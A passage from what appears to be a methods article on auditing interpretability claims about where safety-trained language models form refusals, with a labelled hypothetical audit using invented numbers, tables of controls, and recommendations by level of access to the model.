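That comparison used chat templates only for the tuned models. Weng and colleagues also gave both models in each of six pairs the same input and measured at the same position. The tuned MLP blocks still wrote refusal more strongly in all six pairs, but the pattern across depth varied between models. The evidence for stronger writing of refusal is therefore better than the evidence for a general move to later layers.

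An auditor with full access could extend the claim. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the auditor compares a 32-layer chat model before and after safety training, using 200 harmful requests. "Refusal depth" is the first layer where refusal words score higher than compliant ones in a lens, and continue to do so at every later layer. The auditor decides beforehand to count a shift of less than one layer as no change.

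| Check | Before training | After training | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal depth, raw prompt before and chat prompt after, own lenses | 17.0 | 23.0 | None yet |
| Refusal depth, same chat prompt, own lenses | 19.5 | 23.0 | Readout |
| Refusal depth, same prompt, lens from before training | 19.5 | 22.0 | Readout |
| Refusal depth, same prompt, lens from after training | 20.5 | 23.0 | Readout |
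| First layer where replacing the activation stops the refusal | 15.0 | 15.2 | Mechanism |
| Share of harmful requests refused | 71% | 96% | Behavior |

Using the same prompt removes 2.5 layers of the original 6-layer shift. The new activations still shift the depth by 2.5 layers with either lens, so the lens isn't responsible for that part. Three reruns of the safety training give shifts of 2.1, 2.4 and 2.8 layers. With the four runs as the sample, the 95 percent interval is about 2.0 to 2.9 layers. A harmless fine-tune of equal size shifts the depth by 0.4 layers. The auditor can now make the representation claim that this training recipe makes refusal readable about 2.5 layers later, mostly for reasons other than further training in general.

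The claim was about the decision, though, so the auditor intervenes by replacing the activation at the last prompt token, one layer at a time, with the activation from a matched harmless request. In early layers this has no effect, because later attention brings the harmful content back from earlier tokens. From about layer 15, it stops the refusal. An activation from another harmful request rarely stops it, so the effect isn't simply damage from the replacement. The shift is 0.2 layers, with a 90 percent interval of −0.2 to 0.6, which is inside the margin, so by this measure the decision didn't move.

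A hybrid with the early half of the old model and the late half of the new one refuses 93 percent of requests and has a refusal depth of 21.7. A hybrid with the same early half but the late half of the harmless fine-tune refuses 72 percent. The late layers therefore account for most of the extra refusals and most of the later readout, although this doesn't show that the later readout causes the extra refusals.

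The depth measurements also cover only the 140 requests that both checkpoints refuse, because refusal depth is undefined for a request that a model answers. They therefore exclude the requests on which training changed the outcome. A defensible conclusion is that, on requests refused before and after training, refusal words become readable in later layers, while the last layer at which an intervention can stop the refusal moves by less than one layer. The report should also include the first row of the table, because readers who repeat the usual comparison will get a 6-layer shift and need to know where it comes from.

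Controls can also weaken a claim that at first seems confirmed. Weng and colleagues changed the output of early attention blocks to make models refuse harmless requests, then restored the original output of selected later MLP blocks. In Llama-3.1-8B, this undid 64 percent of the shift towards refusal, but restoring randomly chosen later blocks undid 49 percent. For the reverse change in Gemma4-12B, the figures were 87 and 84 percent. These results support a role for later MLP blocks in general much more than a specific role for the selected blocks.

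### When the full set is too expensive

Most claims don't require retraining a large model 19 times, which nobody will do to publish one comparison. Claims about a training recipe do need reruns, but an audit before release usually concerns one checkpoint, and intervals over prompts and a harmless fine-tune are often enough for that. Even a single rerun gives a rough estimate of the noise floor, although by the formula above it can't support a strong p-value.

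Controls that take little compute also remove much of the apparent shift. In the hypothetical audit, one more pass per prompt eliminated over 40 percent of it. An auditor who only wants leads for behavioral tests can skip most of the procedure. The controls are necessary when someone wants to cite the internal result itself as evidence that a model is safe or unsafe.

Another objection is that checklists can replace judgment. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) recommend tests on random baselines, reports of negative cases, and interventions, citing reporting standards in genetics and medicine as precedents. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigor. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) goes beyond written answers by having evaluators run a study's code and check whether the results are stable over several runs.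 *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) asks researchers to state what must be true for an experiment to support its causal conclusion, which rerunning the code cannot reveal.

Outside auditors often can't run every step. The minimum depends on what they can access:

| Access | Minimum controls | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of both checkpoints | Same saved tokens, two lenses applied to both models, unrelated control words, intervals by prompt, one small harmless fine-tune, one intervention with a matched control | Mechanism, for these two checkpoints |
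| Activations only | Same saved tokens, a second kind of readout, control words, intervals by prompt | Readout, or representation if the developer supplies reruns and both lenses |
| Replies or token probabilities only | Same prompts in a stated format, repeated samples, harmless prompts as a control | Behavior |

The harmless fine-tune in the first row can be a LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Chen and colleagues used LoRAs that changed 0.37 percent of the parameters in 29 steps. But a LoRA that small is a fair reference only for a similarly small change. If the safety training altered all the weights over thousands of steps, the auditor needs the developer to supply a rerun or an unrelated fine-tune of comparable size.
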